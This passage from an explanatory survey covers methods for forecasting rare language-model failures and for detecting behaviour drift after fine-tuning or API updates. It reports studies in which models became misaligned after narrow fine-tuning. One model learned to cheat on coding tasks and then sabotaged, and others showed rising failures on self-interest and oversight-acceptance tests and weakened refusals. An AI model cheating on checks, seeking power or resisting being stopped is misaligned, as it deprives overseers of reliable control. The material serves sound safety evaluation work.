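2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which is higher for riskier scenarios.
3. Take the ten highest scores. Pair the highest with the share 1/*m*, the second highest with 2/*m*, and so on. This share, *S*(ψ), estimates how much of the population is at least that risky.
4. Fit a straight line, ln *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*. The slope *a* is negative because riskier scenarios are rarer.
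5. The worst of *n* scenarios should be about as risky as the top 1/*n* of the population. Setting *S*(ψ) = 1/*n* gives the forecast score, ψ_*n* = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*, and *p* = exp(−exp(−ψ_*n*)) turns it back into a probability.

The straight line comes from *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. Under fairly general conditions, the largest value in a big sample follows one of three types of distribution, whatever the distribution of the individual values. Jones and colleagues assume that their scores lead to the Gumbel type, for which

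*S*(ψ) = 1 − exp(−exp(−(ψ − μ)/β)) ≈ exp(−(ψ − μ)/β) when ψ is large.

Taking logarithms gives a straight line with slope −1/β. Theory does not guarantee the Gumbel type here. Jones and colleagues argue for it by analogy with how regularly a model's errors shrink during training, and then check whether the forecasts work.

Suppose the airline measures 1,000 requests. The riskiest has a failure probability of one in 10,000. The tenth riskiest has a failure probability of one in a million, which is about what the riskiest of 100 requests would have. If the eight requests ranked between them fall on the line connecting these two, the forecast is as follows.

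| Number of requests | −log₁₀ *p* | Failure probability of the worst request |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.0001% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.01% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 6.5% (forecast) |

Each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies the value in the middle column by the same factor, here two-thirds. With the double logarithm, every score corresponds to a probability between 0 and 1. A simpler rule that multiplied the probability itself by 100 each time would give 100% at 100,000 requests and an impossible 10,000% at a million.

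The failure probability of the worst scenario, or *worst-scenario risk*, matters most when someone can find that scenario and use it repeatedly. For ordinary traffic, the airline may care more about *aggregate risk*, the chance of at least one failure when each of *n* scenarios runs once:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p_n*)

With 100,000 requests on the same fitted line, the aggregate risk is about 10%, six times the risk from the worst request alone, because many slightly safer requests add to it. Aggregate risk can also be high when no single request is likely to fail. If each of 100,000 requests has a one-in-100,000 chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

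### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using an AI model to write 100,000 requests for each. They drew samples of 100 to 1,000 requests and forecast the worst-scenario risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The models tested were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, which lack the training that turns a language model into an assistant. These models date from 2024, so the accuracy figures may not hold for current ones.

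The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true worst-scenario risk 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the team forecast from 900 requests to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Fitting a bell curve to all the scores, rather than a line to the top ten, gave an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. If the 72% and the 1.7 describe the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average.

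Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Larger samples reduced the average error from 2.0 orders of magnitude with 100 requests to 1.3 with 1,000. For aggregate risk among up to 500,000 requests, the average error from a sample of 1,000 was also 1.3 orders of magnitude.

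Most of these tests used a stand-in for the real failure. To measure probabilities far below one in a million, the team calculated the chance that the model would produce one fixed sentence containing the harmful information. This takes a single pass through the model, but it misses every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they ran each of 10,000 requests at least 100 times and counted responses that contained a key term. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, but these failures were much more common, which leaves less room for large errors on that scale.

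The method also worked on less hostile scenarios. An AI model wrote 100,000 system prompts that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different jobs and personalities. The team measured how likely Claude was to answer multiple-choice questions with a misaligned option, such as one that increased its own power. The forecasts of the highest probability were off by 5 percentage points on average. They were off by 14 points when no prompt in the sample had made the misaligned answer more likely than the alternative, which is when a developer would most need a forecast.

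Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of requests, but they tested it only up to a few thousand times the sample size. They also drew the sample and the larger set from the same source, while real users change what they ask. The forecasts have no confidence intervals, so the airline couldn't tell whether its 1.7% might really be 0.1% or 20%.

### Why a forecast errs high or low

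In *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) split the forecast error into parts. One part pushes the forecast up even when the true relation is a straight line. Chance scatter in a sample's ten highest scores tends to make the fitted line of log share against score too flat. The forecast uses this line in reverse, from share to score, so a line that is too flat gives a score that is too high.

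The size of this bias depends only on the number of points fitted and the ratio of population to sample size. With ten points and a population 100 times the sample, the average excess equals the rise in the score when the number of scenarios grows 4.6-fold. At 1,000 times the sample, it equals the rise from 9.6-fold growth. If the true line had the slope in the airline's example, a typical error of this kind would turn a worst-request probability of about 0.5% into a forecast of 1.7%. An airline that relied on the forecast would be too cautious, which is safer than underestimating the risk.

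Curvature also contributes to the error. A straight line overshoots if risk levels off near a ceiling, and falls short if the risk scores have a heavier tail than the line assumes. Schwarzer and Niekum tested forecasts from 5,000 WildChat conversations to 50,000 on several scores, including toxicity and response length. In the units of the previous paragraph's bias, a straight tail would give an average error of 0.79, but the actual averages ran from −0.66 to 2.46. The forecast was too low on one score and much too high on others, so no single correction would suit them all.

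The most dangerous error happens when the sample contains no example of a rare failure type. Suppose one refund request in 10,000 comes with a kind of forged document that the agent always accepts. If the type makes up a share ε of the population, the chance that a sample of *m* misses it and a larger set of *N* contains it is

(1 − ε)^*m* × [1 − (1 − ε)^*N*]

For a sample of 1,000 requests and a population of 100,000, this is about 90%. The airline would forecast a worst-request probability of 1.7% from its honest customers' requests, even though the population would contain about ten forgeries that were each certain to succeed. It could not detect the error from the sample, which would look the same if the forgeries did not exist. It would need to sample about 30,000 requests to have a 95% chance of including at least one forgery.

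An evaluator could compare past forecasts with outcomes and adjust new ones by the average error, but the adjusted forecasts would still depend only on the scenarios in the sample. It helps more to look for new failure types directly, by examining real traffic or sampling unusual groups of scenarios more heavily.

As a remedy, Schwarzer and Niekum train the model so that its failures become easier to forecast. During training, they repeatedly split a pool of scenarios into a small sample and a larger set, forecast the larger set's highest risks from the sample, and penalise the model for the squared error. In early versions of the method, many models became predictable by failing more. The final method therefore blocks any change that would reduce the error by raising a scenario's risk.

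They tested it on a game in which a model knows a password and must not reveal it. Most of the prompts were moderately difficult, but about 0.3% were of a much more dangerous type that a small sample usually missed. For Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, training cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold on new passwords, so the error itself shrank nearly eightfold. Training the model directly not to reveal the password made it about as safe, but improved the forecasts less and changed its behaviour in ordinary chats over a hundred times as much.

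On the larger Qwen3-8B, the squared error fell by a factor of only about 1.4, in an experiment with three repeats. The forecasts for this model were better to begin with, so there was less to gain, but the error left after training was also larger than for the small model. It is unclear whether the method would help at the scale of current leading models. The training pool included the dangerous type of prompt, and the test used new passwords but no new types, so it doesn't show that training helps with a failure type nobody has thought of.

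### Importance sampling

The forecasting method requires the failure probability of each sampled scenario, even when that is one in a million. Running each scenario millions of times would take too much compute. *Importance sampling* reduces the number of runs by sampling from an altered version of the model that fails more often, then weighting the results to estimate the original model's failure probability.

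Suppose the airline's agent has a one in 10,000 chance of paying the wrong person on a particular request. 500 runs would have a 95% chance of showing no failures. The airline makes an altered agent that fails this request one time in ten, and 500 runs of that agent produce 50 failures. If each failing response is 1,000 times as likely from the altered agent as from the original, each should count as one-thousandth of a failure. The original agent's estimated failure rate is then 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000.

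In general, let *P*(*x*) be the probability of response *x* from the original model and *Q*(*x*) its probability from the altered one. Let *h*(*x*) be 1 if the response is a failure and 0 if not. With *n* responses from the altered model,

estimated failure probability = (1/*n*) × Σ *h*(*x_i*) × *P*(*x_i*) / *Q*(*x_i*)

The average is correct because the altered model produces each response with probability *Q*(*x*), which cancels the *Q*(*x*) in the weight and leaves *P*(*x*). This works only if the altered model can produce every failing response that the original can.

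In this idealised example, plain sampling would need about 550,000 runs to be as precise as the 500. In practice, the reduction in runs is much smaller because the weights vary. A failing response that is fairly common in the original but very rare in the altered version has an enormous weight, so the estimate is usually too low and occasionally far too high. If the altered agent mostly fails by misreading names, for example, it may never confuse account numbers as the original does, and the evaluator would miss that type of failure.

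Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied the method to five small open models, using 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. They blended each altered model with its original so that every response remained possible. They then used a tenth of the requests to choose the settings expected to give the least variable estimates.

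The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer runs to match the estimates from 10,000 plain runs of each request. 500 runs were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method was also at least as accurate as plain sampling at estimating how often harmless questions led to flattery or made-up facts, with the largest gains where these failures were rarest.

In the plain runs, Llama 3.1 8B's top-scoring response was harmful for 1.6% of requests. After 10,000 runs of each request, 74% of the requests had produced at least one harmful response. Qwen 2.5 7B also started at 1.6% but reached 64%, a difference between the models that was not visible from single responses.

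Ten thousand runs are enough to check an estimated failure rate of one in a thousand, but not one in a billion. Angell and colleagues left out of their comparison any requests that never produced a failure in the plain runs, so it does not test the method on the rarest failures. Some of their estimates are as low as five in a trillion, and there is no direct evidence that these are right.

Grading errors also remain a problem, because importance sampling makes real failures common in the test but doesn't reduce the effect of the grader's false positives. In the airline's example, an acceptable response is slightly more likely from the original agent than from the altered one, so its weight is about 1.1. Wrongly flagging one acceptable response therefore adds as much to the estimate as 1,100 real failures. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, the estimate would average about eleven times the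 true probability. However, there would be only about 50 flags, so people could check them all.

Angell and colleagues also found that the failure probability for one wording of a request is a poor predictor of the probability for other wordings. They had another AI model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request, the estimated probability that Phi-4 would give a harmful response was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording, roughly 200,000 times higher.

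An evaluator therefore needs estimates for many scenarios, and can combine importance sampling with a forecast across them. If *F*(τ) is the share of scenarios with a failure probability of τ or less, the chance that at least one of *n* new scenarios has a failure probability above τ is 1 − *F*(τ)^*n*. Angell and colleagues estimated *F* from 30% of the reworded requests and predicted the worst cases in the other 70% well. This test was fairly easy because rewordings of the same request could appear in both groups, and the second group was only a little over twice the size of the first.

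The method requires access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators of commercial models usually lack. An altered model that fails often is also dangerous, so the evaluator must keep it secure and not connect it to real tools.

### Finding rare outputs with the original model

Two other methods take all their text from the original model and focus on the responses closest to failing. Dorman and colleagues presented one of them, a framework from statistical physics, at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. It starts with a complete response, cuts it at a random point and has the model write a new ending. It then randomly keeps either the new version or the old one, with odds that favour higher scores on the property of interest. After many repetitions, extreme responses become common. The researchers repeat the process with weaker and stronger preferences for high scores, then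 combine the results, weighting each response to cancel the preference.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* uses TinyStories-8M, a model with only eight million parameters that writes simple children's stories, to test a new method for estimating rare failures. A response counted as a failure if a formula based on word and sentence length rated it hard to read. All the responses continued the same opening. Plain sampling of about four million responses found few or none of the most extreme kinds. With about the same amount of computing, the new method produced far more extreme responses. The paper's conference summary estimates that some of these have properties that would occur only once in a hundred trillion ordinary responses.

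The researchers trust these estimates only to the right order of magnitude, because some tail probabilities changed by nearly 100% when they doubled the length of the simulation. The rare responses were still informative. Many of the hardest texts consisted of one syllable repeated dozens of times. No child's story contains such repetition, but the model assigned it quite a high probability once it had started. A developer could use this pattern as a warning sign that takes little compute to check.

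The basic method needs only the model's responses, not its weights, and a score that rises gradually as a response gets closer to failing. Reading difficulty has that property, but a payment to a stranger either happens or doesn't. The airline would have to invent an intermediate score, such as how far the agent has gone towards approving an unverified account, and a poor score wouldn't guide the search towards failures.

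Liu and colleagues use a method called *weighted ensemble*, which also came from physics. The model writes many responses in parallel and pauses at intervals. At each pause, the evaluator groups the unfinished responses by how likely they seem to end in failure, then copies some and drops others so that each group has about the same number. Suppose 98 of 100 unfinished responses look harmless and two look risky. The evaluator continues with 50 of each kind, but the harmless ones keep a total weight of 98% and the risky ones 2%. Each risky response therefore has a weight of 0.04%. If five of them end in failure and none of the others do, the estimated failure probability is 0.2%.

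The estimate is correct on average however the evaluator forms the groups, but poor groups make it vary more. On a task where another small story model writes toxic text about once in 80,000 responses, the best version needed about half as many runs as plain sampling for the same precision. A version that grouped responses only by their toxicity so far needed more than twice as many runs as plain sampling, because most stories that become toxic seem harmless at first. The better versions used the model's internal state to form groups at the early pauses.

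Liu and colleagues also compared their method with that of Angell and colleagues on the same task, using 14,336 responses for each estimate. The published spread of the results implies that Angell's method needed about 1.6 times as many runs as plain sampling for the same precision. In other tests, on three categories of harmful request to Llama 3.1 8B, its average estimates were off by 31% to 129%, against 14% to 26% for the best version of weighted ensemble. These comparisons come from the developers of the rival method, and the second set has only five repeats, but they suggest that the savings of 10 to 20 times depend on the task.

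Even the best weighted ensemble estimates for the toxic stories varied between repeats by more than their own size. An average over 40 repeats was within a few per cent of the truth, but a developer who ran the method once could easily get an estimate several times too high or too low.

Importance sampling can also become inaccurate when the definition of failure changes. Liu and colleagues first estimated the probability of very toxic stories, then lowered the threshold to include milder ones and reused the same responses. The method of Angell and colleagues underestimated the new probability by 58%, because its altered model had concentrated on the very toxic stories. The best weighted ensemble estimates were off by 1% to 2%. An airline that later decides to count partial payments to strangers as failures should therefore build a new altered agent, or at least check that the old one makes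 such payments often enough.

### Guaranteed lower bounds

All of these estimates can be too high or too low. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) calculate a lower bound on a scenario's true failure probability. This bound is certain once the grader is fixed, whereas the lower end of a Clopper-Pearson interval can be too high in a small share of studies.

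A search algorithm can compute a lower bound on the probability of a rare failure, because a language model assigns an exact probability to every response. The possible responses form a tree that branches at each token, and the probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Adding up the probabilities of all the failing paths would give the exact failure probability, but there are far too many paths to check. The algorithm instead searches the branches that seem most likely to contain failures and adds up the probabilities of the failing paths it finds. This sum is a lower bound because any failing paths it misses could only increase the total.

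For example, suppose the algorithm finds a 0.002% probability that the agent begins its response by sending the money to an unverified account. The payment has gone whatever the agent writes next, so every continuation is a failure and the algorithm doesn't need to explore them. More searching can raise the bound but never lower it. If the algorithm later finds a different failing opening with a probability of 0.001%, the bound rises to 0.003%.

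Nazeri and colleagues tested this on Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 3B, with four harmful requests and a budget of only 1,000 tokens for each setting. Plain sampling with the same budget found no failures, so its lower bound on the failure rate was zero and its upper bound was between 4% and 28%. The new method gave a lower bound above zero in nearly every case, ranging from about 4 × 10⁻³⁴ to about 10⁻⁶. In three of the four experiments, the grader only checked whether the response contained one of three terms, so those bounds apply to the chance of a term appearing, and a response that contains one isn't always harmful.

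A lower bound on the failure probability can prove that a model is too dangerous. If the airline allows a failure probability of at most one in ten million for a given request and the lower bound is one in a million, the agent fails the requirement for that request. The search also produces failing responses, which a developer can use in training.

A lower bound on the failure probability can't show that a model is safe. A bound of 4 × 10⁻³⁴ is compatible with a true probability of 4 × 10⁻³⁴, one in a million or 10%. It may be tiny because failures are that rare, or because the search missed the branches where failures are more likely. For one request to Llama 3.2 3B at a temperature of 0.8, the lower bound was about 6 × 10⁻⁷ and the upper limit from plain sampling was 4.9%, so the true probability could lie anywhere between two values that differ by a factor of about 80,000. The airline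 needs to bring down the upper limit to approve a release, and searching for more failures can't do that.

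## Measuring how behaviour changes after retraining

Every estimate so far describes a single version of a model. Suppose the airline fine-tunes its refund agent (trains it further on a small set of examples) to handle baggage claims as well. This changes parameters that the agent also uses for refunds, so the failure rate the airline measured earlier may no longer apply.

### Side effects of retraining

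Training for one purpose can change behaviour that seems unrelated to it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) summarises several cases. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure computer code, and it began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, including a claim that AI should enslave humanity. The effect was small when the training examples presented the same code as educational. Dickson later fine-tuned nine open models on insecure code, and the share of misaligned answers rose from 0.07% to 0.68%. A test with a few hundred runs could easily miss this nearly tenfold rise.

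MacDiarmid and colleagues studied a model that had learned to cheat on its coding tasks during training. It also became misaligned on six other evaluations, including one for sabotage. After further safety training on chat-style prompts, the model looked aligned in chat tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent, so a developer who ran only the chat tests would have missed the problem.

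Harmless training data can have side effects too. Qi and colleagues found that it can weaken a model's refusals, and Kaplan saw the same effect after fine-tuning two small models on correct medical advice. The refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 19 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and by 31 points for Qwen3.5-9B when it answered without first reasoning in writing. Kaplan had not planned these comparisons, and they rest on only 35 requests, so the sizes of the drops are rough.

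### Giving both versions the same scenarios

Suppose the airline runs the old and new versions of its agent once each on the same 1,000 refund requests. The old version fails 20 and the new one fails 30. If each version had been tested on a different set of requests, this would be weak evidence of a change. The usual test for two separate samples gives a p-value of about 0.15, which means two equally reliable versions would differ by at least this much about 15% of the time.

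But both versions faced the same requests, so the airline can compare them request by request.

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 965 | 15 |
| Old version fails | 5 | 15 |

The two versions had the same result on 980 requests, so these requests don't help show which version is worse. If the versions were equally reliable, each of the other 20 would be as likely to be a new failure as a repair, like a coin toss. The chance of 15 or more heads in 20 tosses is 2.07%. Doubling this, to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction, gives a p-value of about 0.04. This is the exact McNemar test.

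The same comparison gives an interval for the size of the change. Miller gives the standard error of a difference between two versions tested on the same scenarios as

SE(paired) = √(SE²(old) + SE²(new) − 2*r* × SE(old) × SE(new))

where *r* is the correlation between the two versions' results. Without pairing, the last term is missing. In the airline's example *r* is 0.60, because 15 requests defeated both versions. The estimated rise is 1.0 percentage points either way, but the 95% interval is 0.1 to 1.9 with pairing and −0.4 to 2.4 without. An unpaired comparison would need about 2,450 requests for each version to be as precise.

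Pairing helps most when failures are concentrated in certain scenarios, because then both versions tend to fail the same ones. If every request had the same small chance of failing, *r* would be close to zero and pairing would gain nothing. When the results of both versions are equally variable, pairing reduces the variance by the fraction *r*. (Miller's worked example puts the reduction at a third for a correlation of 0.5, but the formula gives a half.)

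Some or all of the 15 new failures may be due to chance rather than retraining. If a model fails each of 100 scenarios 10% of the time, two rounds of runs on the *same* version will produce about nine "new" failures and nine "repairs". The test therefore checks for an imbalance between the two. To find out which requests the model now handles worse, the airline has to run each request many times on both versions. It can then apply the paired formula to each request's average results.

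Everything except the model should stay the same, including the grader, the temperature and the software that runs the model. Kaplan found that an unchanged model's score differed by up to about 3 points between rented servers. An airline that compares a new version's score with last month's could mistake such a difference for an effect of retraining.

### Testing the test on an unchanged model

Kaplan checked behavioural tests the way a laboratory checks a scale, by weighing the same object twice and then weighing objects of known weight. The tests put three sets of questions to Qwen3.5-9B, which can write out its reasoning before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has no separate reasoning phase.

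- *Self-interest* has 30 questions about whether the model would turn down resources, access or autonomy that its task doesn't need.
- *Oversight acceptance* has 30 questions about whether it would accept being stopped or modified.
- *Harmful requests* has 35 requests from the public benchmark HarmBench that the model should refuse.

Another model, Llama 3.3 70B, wrote six paraphrases of each question in the first two sets, giving 180 prompts per set. It also graded the answers. Anything short of the right answer counted as a failure, including a hedged answer about accepting more power.

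Kaplan chose self-interest and oversight for the main study after a preliminary run on seven kinds of behaviour. In that run, fine-tuning on harmful data changed the combined score by only 2.6 points, which was within the noise, but raised the self-interest failure rate by about 18 points. A developer who looked only at the combined score would have missed the change. Kaplan picked the two behaviours for their large shifts, which were probably partly luck, so the main study used new questions. In that study, the same kind of training raised the self-interest failure rate by 12 points.

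Each version answered every prompt twice, and Kaplan compared the two sets of answers as though they came from different versions, so any difference had to be noise. Across 40 versions and settings, the two sets of self-interest answers typically differed by about 3 points. The 95% interval for the difference wrongly excluded zero in 2 of the 40 comparisons, which is the 5% expected by chance. An evaluator whose intervals excluded zero in 10 of 40 self-comparisons would know that the intervals were too narrow.

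Kaplan also fine-tuned both models on 6,000 medical questions with answers, varying the share of answers that were subtly harmful so that the strength of each change was known. The other answers were correct, and the questions and amount of training stayed the same. Qwen was trained on eleven mixtures, from 0% to 100% harmful, and Llama on four. Kaplan compared each model with the one trained only on correct answers, rather than the original model, to separate the effect of harmful content from the effect of fine-tuning itself. Kaplan also used a second topic, risky or prudent financial advice, to test whether the results depended on medicine.

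Training on a known dose of harmful data changes behaviour by an unknown amount, so it is a weaker standard for a test than a 100-gram weight is for a scale. It can show that the test responds, and that it responds more to larger doses. Kaplan's method came from an earlier study of techniques that make models cheaper to run, *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026). That study measured two deliberate faults and ranked them in the right order, but their measured sizes differed from the predictions registered beforehand by about a factor of two.

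When the grader marked 600 answers a second time, it gave the same label to 98.5% of them. The grader's inconsistency accounted for 2% to 16% of the variance in individual comparisons, while the models' randomness accounted for 73% to 96%. Kaplan concludes that more questions would improve precision more than a better grader would.

Grading twice only measures consistency, though, so a grader that makes the same mistake both times looks perfect. Kaplan argues that constant mistakes cancel when the same grader marks both versions, and offers the self-comparison as evidence. But a self-comparison involves only one version, so it can't reveal a grader that is more lenient towards one version than the other. Fiedler's biology questions showed how misleading a comparison can be when a grader's error rates differ between models. Even constant error rates shrink a real difference by a factor equal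 to the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. The human check was also limited, with one person labelling 20 answers and an AI assistant labelling 60.

### The smallest change a test can detect

The *minimum detectable drift* is the smallest true change that a test would detect 80% of the time. It equals 2.8 standard errors, because a result must be 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5% level, and the true change must be another 0.84 standard errors beyond that for 80% of results to reach the threshold. For a detection rate of 90%, the minimum is 16% larger.

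| Minimum detectable drift, percentage points | Self-interest | Oversight | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on (75% harmful data against 0%) | 3.2 | 5.7 | 14.7 |
| Qwen, reasoning off (25% against 0%) | 8.0 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Llama (correct advice against original model) | 10.8 | 11.3 | 19.6 |

The test is most sensitive for Qwen with reasoning on because it fails only about 5% of the self-interest prompts, and results near 0% or 100% vary little. Llama fails about 37%, so its results are much noisier. Detecting a 5-point change in Llama's failure rate would take up to 140 questions instead of 30. The 35 harmful requests have no paraphrases and can reveal only very large changes.

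These figures put many published results in doubt. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent answers from each version. Paraphrases of one question aren't independent, and in Kaplan's data they increased the variance up to threefold. Betley and colleagues used eight questions in one evaluation, so even a thousand answers would give only eight independent observations.

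### A change that reasoning hid

With reasoning on, Qwen seemed to resist the harmful training almost completely. When Kaplan switched reasoning off without changing the parameters, the model failed far more often.

| Share of harmful training data | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in self-interest failures, Qwen with reasoning on (points) | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 8.7 | 12.1 |
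| Rise in self-interest failures, Qwen with reasoning off (points) | 4.7 | 15.0 | 30.4 | 36.1 | 42.9 |
| Rise in self-interest failures, Llama (points) | – | – | 18.6 | 26.5 | 30.6 |
| Harmful medical answers, Qwen with reasoning on | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| Harmful medical answers, Qwen with reasoning off | 8% | 25% | 42% | 51% | 54% |

Harmful medical answers are probably more common than the table shows. In a separate check, the grader flagged only 77% of known harmful answers, though it never flagged a correct one. If it was equally accurate on Qwen's own answers, the true rate would be about 70%, not 54%.

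Kaplan also measured the models' internal activations, using code published by Nghiem and colleagues. At 75% harmful data, Qwen's measurement for power-seeking had shifted 71% as far as it did at 100%, which matches the behaviour with reasoning off. But training on correct advice had already shifted this measurement about twice as far as the harmful content shifted it further, without making Qwen's behaviour worse, so a developer who relied on the measurement alone would have had a false alarm.

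A little reasoning hid most of the change. In a later experiment with the model trained on 75% harmful data, failures rose by 21 points when the model did not reason and by 5 points when it reasoned for at most 256 tokens. In most of the runs with reasoning, Kaplan's software cut the model off before it had finished. When meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, replaced the reasoning, failures rose by 15 points, compared with 23 without the filler. This suggests that merely having text before the answer accounts for part of the reduction, but the filler's effect was clearly distinguishable from noise in only one of four comparisons.

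One explanation is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how Qwen answers directly. Another is that reasoning lets the original safety training take effect again. A third is that Qwen fails so rarely with reasoning on that small differences are hard to detect, but this cannot account for a gap of 30 points. Qwen does not seem to have hidden misaligned reasoning behind aligned answers, since misaligned reasoning led to an aligned answer in only 6 of 349 cases for the 75% model. Training on the same answers with reasoning included would test the first explanation, but Kaplan did not try this.

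Companies often shorten or switch off reasoning to save money, and a test with full reasoning does not cover those uses. The reasoning setting is part of the scenario population, so the airline should test its agent with every setting it might use.

The exact sizes are less certain than the pattern. With reasoning off, the model trained on 75% harmful data showed rises of 30, 21 and 23 points in three separate experiments. This spread is wide for one set of parameters and suggests that some noise arises between experiments, which comparing the model with itself within one experiment would miss. Most mixtures also had only one training run.

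Both models are small, with eight or nine billion parameters, and Kaplan deliberately caused the changes with data known to be harmful. The study doesn't show how much behaviour shifts in an ordinary update, or whether reasoning hides as much in leading models. AI judges also rated the questions 6 out of 7 for how likely they were to come from a test, although answers to the self-interest questions that looked most like tests shifted no less than answers to the others.

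### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "no change"

Two of Kaplan's comparisons found no significant change in self-interest.

| Comparison with the model trained on correct advice | Estimated rise in failures | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 75% harmful data, reasoning on | 1.2 points | −0.9 to 2.9 |
| Qwen, 25% harmful data, reasoning off | 4.7 points | −0.3 to 9.2 |

The first result makes a rise of more than 3 points unlikely. The second is compatible with a rise of 9 points, so it is closer to inconclusive than to evidence of no change. The default in a significance test is that nothing has changed, so a small or noisy study can easily miss a real change unless the change is very large.

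An *equivalence test* starts from the assumption that behaviour has changed by at least a chosen margin, whereas an ordinary significance test starts from the assumption of no change. The evaluator sets the margin in advance, at the largest change that would not matter. The method uses two one-sided tests, one against a rise as large as the margin and one against an equally large fall, each with a 5% chance of error. This is equivalent to checking that the 90% confidence interval for the change lies inside the margin, because a 90% interval leaves 5% at each end.

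Suppose the airline regards a change of up to 0.5 points as harmless. On 1,000 requests, the new version has six new failures and five repairs. The estimated rise is 0.1 points, but the 90% interval runs from −0.4 to 0.6, so the airline can't claim equivalence. If it had found the same proportions in 4,000 requests, the interval would be −0.2 to 0.4 and the airline could claim equivalence. With a very large sample, it could find a statistically significant rise that is still within the 0.5-point margin, and would then know that the new version is slightly worse, but not by enough to matter.

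The strength of the claim depends on the margin. In the earlier study, Kaplan declared a margin of 0.3 on a rating scale, smaller than any effect the judge had flagged as noticeable in pilot runs. The October study used 5 percentage points as a reference but did not formally fix it before the measurements. Kaplan also reports the smallest margin each result would satisfy, such as 2.9 points for the first row of the table, so that readers can apply their own standard. That figure leaves out variation between servers, which can reach about 3 points.

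A margin of 5 percentage points may be reasonable for a behaviour that occurs in 40% of runs, but it is far too wide for a rare failure, because a rise from 0.1% to 4% would count as no change. The airline could instead set the margin as a ratio, such as no more than double the old rate, but it would need enough runs to observe a fair number of failures in each version.

### Changes in models behind an API

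Many businesses use a model through an API, which lets their software send prompts to a provider's servers. The provider may update the model at any time. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), an early attempt to measure the effects, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. These models are long out of date, but the study shows how easily people can misread a change in behaviour.

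GPT-4's accuracy at telling whether a number is prime fell from 84% to 51% in its June version. Half of the numbers were prime and the June version called almost all of them composite, so its score was bound to be close to 50%, and the fall does not by itself show a loss of ability. The June version had also stopped working through the problem step by step, although the prompt told it to. On 50 programming problems, the share of answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around its code. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, 70% of the June version's answers passed, compared with 52% of the earlier version's. The June version was therefore much worse for customers whose software ran the output directly, but better for those who copied out the code by hand.

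In the study, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers to a survey of opinions changed between the March and June versions. As a baseline, the team also ran each version twice. Only 2.8% of answers changed for March and 7.0% for June, so most of the 27% was a real difference between versions. On a medical exam, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by only 0.8 points, yet 27.9% of its answers changed. Corrections to old mistakes must have offset some of the new ones. The team gave no rerun figure for the exam, so it is unclear how many of the changes were random.

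Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) found that behaviour changed greatly under a single API name, gpt-5-chat-latest. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, they tested how ChatGPT models respond to users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. An AI model played the user in 14 conversations of 20 turns each, and GPT-5 graded the replies. They compared their October 2025 results with those of an August benchmark that had used the same opening messages. In August, harmful behaviour such as reinforcing a delusion was about ten times as common as helpful behaviour under that API name. By October, helpful behaviour was more common by a similar factor.

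GPT-4o's results hardly changed between the same two dates, which makes it less likely that the simulated user or the grader caused the reversal. Fourteen conversations is a small sample, but a reversal this large is hard to attribute to chance. OpenAI describes the name of the model whose results reversed as pointing to the version currently used in ChatGPT, so a customer who read the documentation could have expected changes, though the size and direction of this one would still have been a surprise.

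Even that API name did not fully match the app's behaviour. Kirgis and colleagues also tested the ChatGPT website by hand, and GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as on the website. An evaluator who tracks only the API may therefore miss changes that affect the app's users, or report changes that those users never see.

Downloadable models also change from one release to the next, though each release stays fixed. *The Moving Target* audited three generations each of four model families (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma). Scores on five tests of trustworthiness changed between generations well beyond what chance would explain, so a safety score for one generation is poor evidence about the next. Kaplan also cites a study by Naser that traced shifts in moral values across successive versions of 14 models, and points out that none of these studies of released models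 stated the smallest change it could detect.

### Detecting a silent change

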